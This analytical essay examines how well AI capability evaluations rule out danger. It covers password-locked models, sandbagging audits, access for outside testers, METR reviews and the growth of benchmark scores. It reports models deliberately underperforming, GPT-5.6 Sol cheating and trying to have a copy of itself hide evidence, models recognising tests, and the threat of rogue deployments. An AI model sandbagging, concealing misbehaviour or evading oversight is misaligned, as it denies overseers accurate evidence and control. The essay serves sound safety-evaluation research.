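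The public record of judgment also looks good. With Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, it led developers to take more care than the evidence strictly required. But outsiders know about these cases because the developers announced the added caution, and they would have no such announcement to make if judgment had led them to take less care. OpenAI may have been right to rate o3 below High in biology despite its strong test results, since written questions are a weak proxy for laboratory work. Without knowing the threshold, however, outsiders can't tell whether o3 fell short of it or whether the advisory group set aside an indicative result.

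A company can publish its thresholds and still use judgment. It could release its indicative scores with each model and explain every case where it overruled them, in either direction, while keeping the test questions private. OpenAI already commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Publishing that record with the scores would add little security risk, and it would let outsiders see how often the company decided that a model was below a threshold when the evidence was above it.

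## When does a low score show that a model is safe?

A developer that places a model below a capability threshold claims that the model cannot do something, but tests are much better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot. If a model breaks into a simulated network once, without cheating or having seen the solution in training, it can break into that network. If it fails, the testers know only that they did not get it to succeed. A different prompt, an additional tool or fifty more attempts might have changed the result.

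Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some "reasonable" prompt would bring out such answers. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the ability. In a test of translating French words, for example, a tester may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. One good prompt is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but showing that it does not would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

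A low score can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, depending on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model has the ability, and the model then fails the test. If the test reveals the ability nine times in ten when it is there, the chance drops to about 4 per cent. If the test reveals it half the time, the same score lowers the chance only to 18 per cent, and if the test reveals it one time in five, only to 26 per cent.

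### The chain behind ruling out

A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes evaluations as crucial to such arguments. A low score can rule out a danger only if the threat model covers the attackers who matter and any model able to help them would pass the proxy task. The testers must also have elicited about as much capability from the model as those attackers would, and the result must still hold in the real world after release.

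Suppose a developer wants to show that its model, Hazel, could not help a small criminal gang shut down a hospital's computers. Testers give Hazel 50 exercises in a simulated hospital network, and it completes two.

A model too weak to help an outside gang attack a hospital might still be enough for an employee who already has a password, because the employee needs less help. METR similarly objected that the threat model in OpenAI's gpt-oss study left out an attacker who starts from a version of the model that someone else has already improved.

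The exercises may also be the wrong proxy. If Hazel can't find its way around a simple, poorly defended network, it probably can't manage a hospital's. But if the simulated network has better defences than most hospitals, Hazel's 48 failures are weak evidence that it couldn't attack a real one. An easy proxy is therefore better than a hard one for ruling out danger, as long as the real attack requires everything the proxy requires. A model that fails written questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help in the lab, whereas one that answers them all may or may not be. But models soon pass easy tests, and a test can't rule out danger once the model has passed it.

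The most familiar problem is that poor elicitation can produce a low score. With a better scaffold, Hazel's two successes might have been twenty. Because of this, METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them, and developers add a safety margin.

Finally, a result may not carry over to the model that people use. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government testing institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and warned that an updated version might give different results. They called their findings a partial assessment and told readers not to take them as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate for release. They wrote that judging the size and probability of a risk required considering a range of factors they had not evaluated.

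Small doubts about each step add up. If Hazel's developer is 90 per cent sure of each of the four steps, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 66 per cent sure of all four (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). The other 34 per cent is the chance that at least one step fails, not the chance that Hazel is dangerous. If a step fails, the low score is no longer a reason to think Hazel is safe, and the developer is back to whatever it believed before the test.

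### Abilities locked behind a password

Testers can rarely check their own elicitation, because they don't know how much ability they missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a known amount of hidden ability. METR suggests using such models as an optional check on a team's elicitation.

They started with capable small models such as Deepseek-7B and, in most cases, trained them further to do well on a task. They then trained each model to give its best answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, when it did not. The hidden ability is the gap between the model's scores with and without the password. Finally, they tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

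The four main tasks consisted of 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining why a piece of code is wrong, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

Fine-tuning on a single high-quality answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long written answer, and 512 answers were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches a model less than a full solution does and is easier to memorise. Training on the reference explanations never brought the model up to its score with the password on the task of explaining faulty code.

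When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own full ability, and more demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this finding to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, which tried to draw out those abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If Claude 3 was much better than its predecessor at those tasks, this method could have missed some of the difference.

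Fine-tuning on one locked subject also unlocked others. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored the model's performance in the rest, and this usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although results varied on the multiple-choice questions. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others. A tester who fine-tunes a model only on unrelated harmless tasks could therefore fail to uncover a hidden ability.

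Sometimes a tester has no good answers to show the model but can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The researchers tried several ways of training on such judgements alone. In one, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this for 50 rounds, which meant grading 32,000 answers. These methods recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faulty code. They did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B is so bad at mathematics that the locked model gave few correct answers to reward. The methods recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random text.

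These results are encouraging for a tester who can fine-tune the model and has a few expert answers. They are much less encouraging for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write the demonstrations. Grading the model's own answers can replace demonstrations only if the model sometimes succeeds by default.

The locks may also be easier to open than any that occur naturally. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had recently trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it may have been easy to recover. To see how much this mattered, they trained very small models from scratch to be locked, on a toy task of applying functions to short strings of numbers. These models could still be unlocked, but doing so took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning.

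The experiment covers only abilities that the right prompt would have brought out. It does not measure what tools and scaffolds add, so it has little bearing on failures like those of gpt-oss in hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to make their locks resist clever prompting, so the models are a poor test of whether prompting alone would be enough to bring out hidden abilities.

### Sandbagging as a game

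*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives some evidence about prompting. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team of researchers fine-tuned five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions. A second team then tried to identify those models by studying their outputs, examining their internal workings or training them further.

Training consistently brought out the hidden performance with only one correct demonstration of the task, while prompting did not do so reliably. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that had not been sandbagging, so a tester who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would be wrong about some models.

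The false alarms are a much smaller problem for measuring what a model can do than for detecting sandbagging. If one demonstration raises an honest model's score, the original score still underestimated what a user with fine-tuning access could get. The study recommends that developers train models on the same kind of task as the test to remove possible sandbagging in the short term, and it calls for further research to make sure the method keeps working.

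Both experiments used artificial models, and neither can show how often deployed models hide an ability. They do suggest that a tester using prompts alone could easily miss an ability hidden in this way, but would probably find it with fine-tuning and a good demonstration. A low score after both would therefore be good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Access for outside testers

Outside testers usually have to rely on prompts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them and how much time they have. It proposes three levels, each including everything in the one before, and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

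| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Prompts and answers, including a refusal-free version, written reasoning and the option to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; the probabilities the model gives its words | Internal states; full control over fine-tuning |
| Information | System prompt, outline of the training data, statements about the company's own tests | Detailed account of how the company ran its tests | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data, scaffold design |
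| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| EU standard | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Testers can fine-tune the model only from Level 2. At Level 1 they get a version that doesn't refuse to answer, but they can't train it, and training was the only method that reliably recovered hidden ability in both experiments. METR's published list of what OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.6 Sol includes the model's raw written reasoning but no fine-tuning, so METR had Level 1 access on this scale.

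Testers often have less time than the table suggests. The evaluator Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside testers more than 20 business days. In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat runs that went wrong. METR hoped to fit its elicitation procedure into a month. A team with only a week would have to skip most of it, including the steps meant to distinguish a weak model from a badly tested one.

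Over a longer period, the company may keep changing the model, so the testers may end up measuring something different from what it releases. Companies also have reasons to restrict access. Testers who control the filters would learn how to get around them, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Someone with the word probabilities could work out parts of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies could handle most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and issuing temporary accounts, as other industries do with auditors. They consider Level 2 feasible today. Level 3 is more speculative, since no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model.

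More of one kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for less of another. A tester who has read the whole training set may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), which is much easier to find by examining the model's internals. Extra documents also help little if testers don't have time to read them.

Contracts limit what testers can tell the public. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR, both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

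METR negotiated more independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four participating companies could not veto the report, but each could leave without public notice until it had approved the release of its private information. A company that disliked how an assessment was going could therefore have kept it from the public, which is a reason for some caution about reassuring results that do appear. METR also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

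### The upper bounds METR could not give

METR has often said explicitly that its low scores established little. In September 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks in autonomy and AI research. Neither model beat the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

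Early in 2025, METR thought GPT-4.5 was similarly unlikely to pose large risks. METR (2025) explained that this belief came mainly from its general understanding of what current models could and could not do. Its own tests and the results OpenAI had shared were consistent with the belief but were not enough to rule out every large-scale risk, partly because a test before public release does not address the danger from a model the company is already using internally.

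In November 2025, METR projected its time-horizon measure six months ahead at an aggressive rate and found that models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it was testing, would still pose low risk. The conclusion held only if trends continued, and METR could not rule out a sudden jump from a new algorithm or a very large increase in computing power. It also depended on the model's written reasoning and on OpenAI's unverified assurances. Even so, it is closer to a real upper bound than anything METR had offered for o1-preview.

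Cheating in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation left METR without a reliable time horizon to extrapolate from. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, chiefly because it judged Sol to be close to existing models. Such an argument can be no stronger than the case that the existing models are safe, and it needs renewing whenever the state of the art advances.

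### When models pass the tests

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A developer that planned to cite a low score as evidence of safety can then no longer do so. ExploitBench stopped being useful for this purpose once Astra had a perfect score.

A developer can build harder tests, as OpenAI did with new browser flaws for Astra. It can also argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, instead of claiming that the model lacks the ability. Here too, a successful attack proves that a filter can be bypassed, but a failed one shows only that the testers didn't find a way through. The failure is again more informative when the testers have more access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of the filters' design and known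 weaknesses, so those testers were better placed than an attacker starting from nothing.

Anthropic argued more broadly in its *Risk Report* of February 2026 that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. It gave METR private material and asked for a review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk may still have been very low. The case shows how outside review can help when a developer relies on an overall judgement, because a reader who saw only the published conclusion would have had little to check it against.

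METR's report on the four companies asks whether AI agents working inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR found it plausible that the agents could start a small one in February and March 2026, but judged that they lacked the means to make one that would withstand serious efforts to stop it. Most of the reassurance still came from this limit on ability, which METR expected to weaken substantially within months.

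GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR found this somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR also credited OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

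METR accepts that, by this argument, it could become more worried if the next model misbehaves much less, because the model may be better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. A clean record therefore has the same weakness as a low score. Some of the incidents that OpenAI reported already point towards concealment, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Models now often remark that they may be under test, and *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often recognise a test without saying so.

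METR doesn't think a traditional pre-release test can settle whether a model that shows fewer signs of misalignment is safer, because answering that question requires deep access to the company's internal systems. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to examine a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. METR would also assess whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

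## How hard did the agent and coding benchmarks push the models?

Much of the public evidence about AI agents comes from benchmarks. Since 2023, researchers have published sets of tasks in which a model must use a browser, a command line or other tools, and other teams have then tried to beat the first scores. How well a score reflects a model's limits depends on how hard people tried to raise it.

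### Seven benchmarks and the reasons for them

Several of the best-known benchmarks grew out of an interest in useful agents. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a store-management system. They hoped that agents for everyday tasks would "significantly augment human capabilities, improve efficiency, and increase accessibility". A month later, for *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran 27 large language models (LLMs) in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and a simulated household. They saw an "urgent need to evaluate LLMs as agents".

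For *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions that are simple but tedious for a person, such as how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial. They thought solving them all "would represent a milestone in AI research". They mention the safety of tool use only as a topic for questions that others might write.

MLAgentBench tests whether an agent can do machine-learning research, for example by improving a model that classifies images. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, December 2023) introduced it with the question "Can we build AI research agents to perform these long-horizon tasks?" The abstract gives only scientific reasons for testing this ability, but risk testers also care about it because an agent that does AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

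Concern about misuse appears in the two hacking benchmarks. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built *InterCode*, a coding benchmark, because earlier ones had models write a program in one go, without running it and fixing mistakes. They mentioned hacking puzzles only as an example of how others could extend it. When they built that extension, InterCode-CTF, their reason changed. *Language Agents as Hackers* raised the question of agents' "misuse as malicious cybersecurity actors", and they presented it at a workshop subtitled "Security as Key to AI Safety". *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) similarly cites "increasing concerns about their misuse in cybersecurity" and was meant to give policymakers evidence.

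| Benchmark | Tasks | Its makers' set-up | Best first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, July 2023 | 812 tasks on copied websites | Two styles of prompt, with and without one instruction | GPT-4, 14%; people, 78% |
| AgentBench, August 2023 | Eight environments | One plain prompt, one attempt | GPT-4, 4.01, about four times the average model |
| GAIA, November 2023 | 466 research questions | GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 15%; people, 92% |
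| InterCode-CTF, 2023 | 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level | Up to ten commands per puzzle | GPT-4, 40% |
| MLAgentBench, 2023 | 13 machine-learning tasks | One agent design | Claude 3 Opus, 37.5% (2024 version) |
| Cybench, August 2024 | 40 professional hacking puzzles | Four scaffolds, up to three attempts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20% |

Terminal-Bench, a newer benchmark, has become the standard test for agents that work at a command line, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, including compiling code, training models and some security work. People wrote and checked each task, which comes with its own isolated computer, automatic tests and a worked solution.

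### The makers' own effort

For AgentBench, Liu and colleagues used what they called the most primitive form of step-by-step prompting, with no repeated attempts, because most people would run an agent that way. This method suits a test of ordinary use but is a poor guide to the most a model can do. Across all 27 models, 53 per cent of runs on the database tasks ended because the model wrote its answer in the wrong format and was not allowed to try again. Under METR's later guidelines, testers would probably have classed many of these failures as spurious and fixed them.

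Removing one instruction from the WebArena prompt raised GPT-4's success rate on possible tasks by half, from 8.6 to 13.0 per cent, and its overall score from 11.7 to 14.4 per cent. Some of the tasks are impossible by design, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, so Zhou and colleagues at first told the models to stop if they thought a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 55 per cent of the possible tasks. Without it, GPT-4 recognised only 44 per cent of the impossible tasks, down from 78 per cent, so METR would call this a trade-off failure. A shop's customers might prefer the more cautious agent, but an attacker would delete the instruction.

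Later researchers have questioned WebArena's tasks as well as its scores. *WebATLAS* (2025) uses a cleaned subset of 165 tasks on the grounds that many of the originals are impossible, and cites the human score of 78 per cent as evidence. This evidence is weak because Zhou and colleagues attributed half of the human failures to slips such as misreading the request or giving an incomplete answer.

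Huang, Vora and colleagues (2024) built one agent for *MLAgentBench* and ran it on several models. Success ranged from 100 per cent on long-established datasets to zero on recent contests that may have begun after the models' training, so some of the successes may reflect familiarity with the data. *FML-bench* (2025) criticises the tasks as mostly single-file scripts, unlike real research code. *MLE-bench*, a larger successor, used other people's scaffolds rather than its own. Its best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview with a scaffold called AIDE, reached at least the level of a bronze medal in 16.9 per cent of 75 online contests.

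Cybench pushed its models harder than most benchmarks did. In the main run, each agent had one attempt of at most 15 steps per task and remembered only the last three steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of the 40 tasks. Cybench then gave the two strongest models three attempts in each of four scaffolds, one of which added web search. Sonnet's best total rose to eight tasks. GPT-4o went from five to seven with the original scaffold, but solved only six with web search. Cybench also raised the length limit on o1-preview's answers after the model often returned nothing, which is the kind of fix METR recommends.

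Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues gave this weakness as one reason why publishing their agent would do limited harm, although they expected agents to improve. But the models had at most three short attempts at each task and a three-step memory, so their low scores are weak evidence that the risk was low.

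Benchmark makers have little reason to push models much harder than this. A new benchmark will stay useful for years if the best model scores 15 per cent, but it has little room left to measure progress if a well-tuned agent already scores 80 per cent.

### Why a leaderboard rewards better scaffolds

Other teams have the opposite incentive, because they are competing for the top score on a leaderboard. That score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Very few organisations can train a better model, but a small team can write a better scaffold in a few weeks and move up the leaderboard with the same model as everyone else. When a team describes its method, its rivals can copy it and build on it. The top score never falls, so it continues to reflect the gains from each useful trick. A company selling an agent and a student who wants a publication will both do this work without thinking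 about catastrophic risk.

Mialon and colleagues withheld the answers to 300 GAIA questions so that they could run a leaderboard. They had designed the questions so that the set-up would have little influence on scores, but it mattered a great deal. They chose GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question and called the resulting score of 15 per cent an "oracle" estimate, meaning what GPT-4 might achieve if it could pick its tools perfectly. AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 pick its own tools, did worse than GPT-4 with no tools on some of the easier questions.

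*Eliza* (2025), a report on a toolkit for building agents, lists scores from 4 per cent for GPT-4 alone to 49 per cent for an agent called Langfun. Better models explain part of the rise, since GPT-4o scored 29 per cent in the same table. *Long Term Memory* (2024) describes an agent called Omne that took first place in October 2024 with 40.5 per cent. Omne first used o1-preview to judge whether a question needed outside information. A reasoning module answered those that did not, and a group of GPT-4o agents with a browser, a search engine and a file reader handled the rest. A year later, in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 23 combinations of model and scaffold reached 64.8 per cent. That score is for the 165 questions with public answers, which models may have seen in training, so it is not strictly comparable with scores on the 300 with hidden answers.

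Competition of this kind limits attempts and spending in ways that would not constrain an attacker. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), the report of another GAIA competitor, mostly gives single-run averages instead of pass@k. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4 got 107 questions right for $666, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 106 right for $122. A table that shows prices steers people towards the cheaper agent because hardly any customer would pay $543 for one more correct answer, though someone who needed that answer might.

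Some researchers now have AI agents try to raise benchmark scores. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) starts with an unaltered copy of Terminus 2, the scaffold supplied with Terminal-Bench. With it, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 development tasks, or 58 per cent. AI agents then tried to improve on that result using only those 36 tasks, while the researchers kept the other 53 for the final test. The International Network recommends this separation for risk testing, though this project had an ordinary research aim.

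A scaffold tuned to a leaderboard can do well there and poorly on other tasks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in existing benchmarks often differ from developers' real work, so high scores may not carry over to it. This matters more to a company choosing a coding assistant than to a risk tester, who can still learn from a high score that the ability exists. But it weakens any forecast of what the same agent would do in a real attack.

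### From 29 to 95 on the same puzzles

InterCode-CTF has the clearest record of later attempts to raise scores. GPT-4 solved 40 of its 100 puzzles in the original study. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 (29 per cent) in a study of dangerous capabilities. EnIGMA, an agent with specially designed interactive tools, then solved 72 of 100. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported 81 of 85 (95 per cent) after a few weeks of work with well-known methods.

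The team began with the original design, which showed the agent only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result. With ten tries per puzzle instead of one, GPT-4's score rose from 47 to 62 per cent. The records then showed obvious faults. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, and they tried to use programs that weren't installed. The team allowed more turns, let the agent see its whole history, installed the missing programs and used a feature that makes the model give its commands in a fixed format.

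Next they had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before every command, which brought the score to 83 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in a single try with the original design. With more turns, up to five attempts and a plan written by o1-preview, the agent reached 95 per cent. A much more elaborate method, in which the agent explored several lines of attack in parallel, did no better.

The gain is far larger than the 8 points that METR's best scaffold added to its basic one, probably because METR's basic scaffold was already sound, unlike InterCode's. Greater effort had also nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on SWE-bench Verified.

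The 95 per cent score needs some qualification. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 puzzles, mostly because they needed internet pages that were no longer available or required vision. They solved nine more puzzles than EnIGMA, a smaller lead than 95 against 72 per cent suggests. They also suspected that the models had seen some of the answers. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns, though those seven may just have been easy. If all nine came from memory, and the agent could not have solved them otherwise, the score would fall to 72 of 85, or about 85 per cent, still far above the first results.

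The lowest score of the four came from the study most explicitly concerned with danger. The model may explain part of the difference, since Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4 are different models and OpenAI's models may have been trained on more of the puzzles. Even so, a concern with risk didn't by itself produce a high score. Turtayev and colleagues were also concerned with risk, and presented their result as a warning that earlier studies had missed much of what models could do. They wrote that InterCode-CTF was now saturated and that future risk tests would need harder puzzles. More than a year later, according to *Capture the Flags* (2026), InterCode-CTF and Cybench were still in wide use, and Inspect, an open-source program for running such tests, included both.

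### Naptime

Some of the best early elicitation came from people who wanted a better tool for their own work. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for security flaws in software. *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the team began building a scaffold for this work in mid-2023 and called it Naptime because it might one day let them nap while it ran. Glazunov and Brand (2024) wanted models to reproduce "the systematic approach of a human security researcher" and hoped to find flaws that automated methods miss, especially those that fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs, cannot reach.

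Meta had recently published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which language models did disappointingly at exploiting flaws. According to Turtayev and colleagues, Project Zero's Naptime raised the best score from 5 to 100 per cent on buffer overflows, in which an attacker writes past the end of a block of memory, and from 24 to 76 per cent on a harder set of memory attacks. Project Zero also gave the models repeated attempts, which accounts for some of the improvement. Specialists who knew how people find such flaws needed only about a year of work to reach a full score on one of the tests, though a reader of Meta's original results could easily have concluded that models were years away from this kind of work.

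In November 2024 Google announced that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. As Willison recounts in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and looked for variants of previously reported flaws. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached a released version. This is better evidence of hacking ability than either CyberSecEval score, since nobody had planted the flaw and no answer existed for the model to memorise. The Project Zero team uncovered this skill while trying to help defenders, but it would also help attackers.

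### Studies that test yesterday's models

Many people get their idea of what AI can do from applied studies, in which researchers try a model on a problem in medicine, law, education, coding or science. These researchers usually aren't competing for a score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 such papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. It compared the model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the study, using the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

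The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same index, and it grew by about 4 points a year. But most papers do not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. In the 746 papers that state the date and have a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. If the estimated dates are too late, the audit compares some papers with models that did not yet exist when the researchers ran their tests, and 10.45 is too high. However, researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully, in which case 3.52 is too low for the other papers.

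Results can depend on a model's version and settings as well as its age. A cheaper version of a model may be much weaker than the full one, and many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. Among papers on models with such a mode, only 2.2 per cent of abstracts and 21.2 per cent of full texts report whether the researchers turned it on. An estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts nonetheless draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

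Small shortfalls in a study's set-up can compound. If each of nine aspects of the set-up loses 5 per cent of a model's ability, and the losses are independent, the study captures 0.95^9, or 63 per cent, of that ability. At 10 per cent each, it captures 39 per cent. Gringras and Salahshoor offer this only as an illustration, because a good choice on one aspect can make up for a bad one on another.

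Gringras and Salahshoor audited applied studies, not leaderboards, where entrants have every reason to use the newest model. They did not rerun the studies, so the audit does not show that the results would change. A newer model with better settings might fail at the same task for the same reason. The audit still undermines the use of such a study as proof that the best models lack an ability, particularly when the study does not state which settings produced the failure.

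### What the effort leaves out

Almost all of these researchers tested models as the developers release them, refusals included. This makes little difference in GAIA or WebArena, where hardly any of the tasks would provoke a refusal, but it can matter in hacking. Zhang and colleagues met refusals in their first trials and avoided most of them by telling the model that it was a cybersecurity expert taking part in a challenge, but two Claude models still refused at times. A helpful-only version would have removed the doubt about whether refusals affected the results, but outside academics seldom have one. In biology, refusals can distort the results completely, as they did for the released version of gpt-oss.

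Fine-tuning is also rare, and hardly anyone does it with harm in mind. Competitors mostly rent a commercial model and write a program around it. Hacking is an exception. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes CTF-Dojo, a project that trained agents on 486 records of solved puzzles and gained up to 11.6 points. That is a larger gain than OpenAI got from training gpt-oss in hacking, although the models and tests differ. The CTF-Dojo team kept any record that ended with the right flag, without checking how the agent had found it, so some of the training may have taught shortcuts. No leaderboard rewards gathering the specialist data that an attacker would want for a pathogen.

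The greatest difference is in what people do after a low score. Benchmark makers welcome one because it shows that their tasks are hard. Researchers running an applied study can publish it as a finding about AI. Competitors will work to improve it, but only until their agent is ahead of its rivals, and only on a benchmark that other people are watching. None of them has to declare, as METR would have evaluators do, that they know of no easy way to do much better. Dozens of teams wanted to beat GAIA's early scores, so those scores did not last. On a benchmark that few people enter, a low score can stand for years just because nobody tries again.

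## Which tests have served as both benchmark and risk evidence?

SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, began as an academic benchmark in October 2023. Ten months later OpenAI adopted a version of it as evidence about catastrophic risk, while other teams kept competing for the top score on the same tasks.

### Fixing real software

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each began as an issue, usually a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, in one of 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The benchmark then runs the tests that the project's programmers wrote for the real fix, along with older tests that should still pass. Jimenez and colleagues wanted a harder benchmark because models already scored near the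 top of existing ones, and they saw progress on it as a step towards more practical and autonomous models.

The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the problems. It had no tools, and wrote its whole fix after reading files that a search program had picked out because they seemed relevant. At one of the length limits the researchers tried, for almost half of the problems, the program found none of the files that needed changing. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8 per cent.

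In May 2024, several of the same researchers introduced *SWE-agent*, a scaffold with a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search command that returns short summaries, and an editor that rejects changes containing syntax errors (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47 per cent of the problems with this scaffold, compared with 1.31 per cent using the search program.

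On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 problems, the same model solved 2.67 per cent with the search program, 11 per cent with a plain command line and 18 per cent with SWE-agent. Just over half of the gain came from letting the model run commands, and the rest from better tools. Yang and colleagues improved those tools by reading records of the agent's work on separate development problems, much as METR's guidelines recommend. They did this because they thought agents, like human programmers, needed software designed for them. They also stopped each attempt once it had cost $4.

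### OpenAI's checked subset

The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI used in August 2024 had a category for model autonomy. The ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key part of its Medium level, so OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track that ability. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), its testers found that the benchmark systematically understated what models could do, because some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to ability.

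Some issue descriptions were too vague, some tests rejected correct solutions, and the software sometimes failed to install properly. In one task, a user complained that a program ignored a setting. The hidden test required the fix to produce a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model never saw.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers examined each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3 per cent in which at least one of them found a serious fault. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the longer ones as possible, and worked with the original researchers to release them as SWE-bench Verified.

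With the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 16 per cent of the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent of the new subset. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, since fewer than 10 per cent of the new ones would take a developer over an hour, compared with about 22 per cent of the old ones. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly the easier ones, as OpenAI would expect if it had removed impossible tasks.

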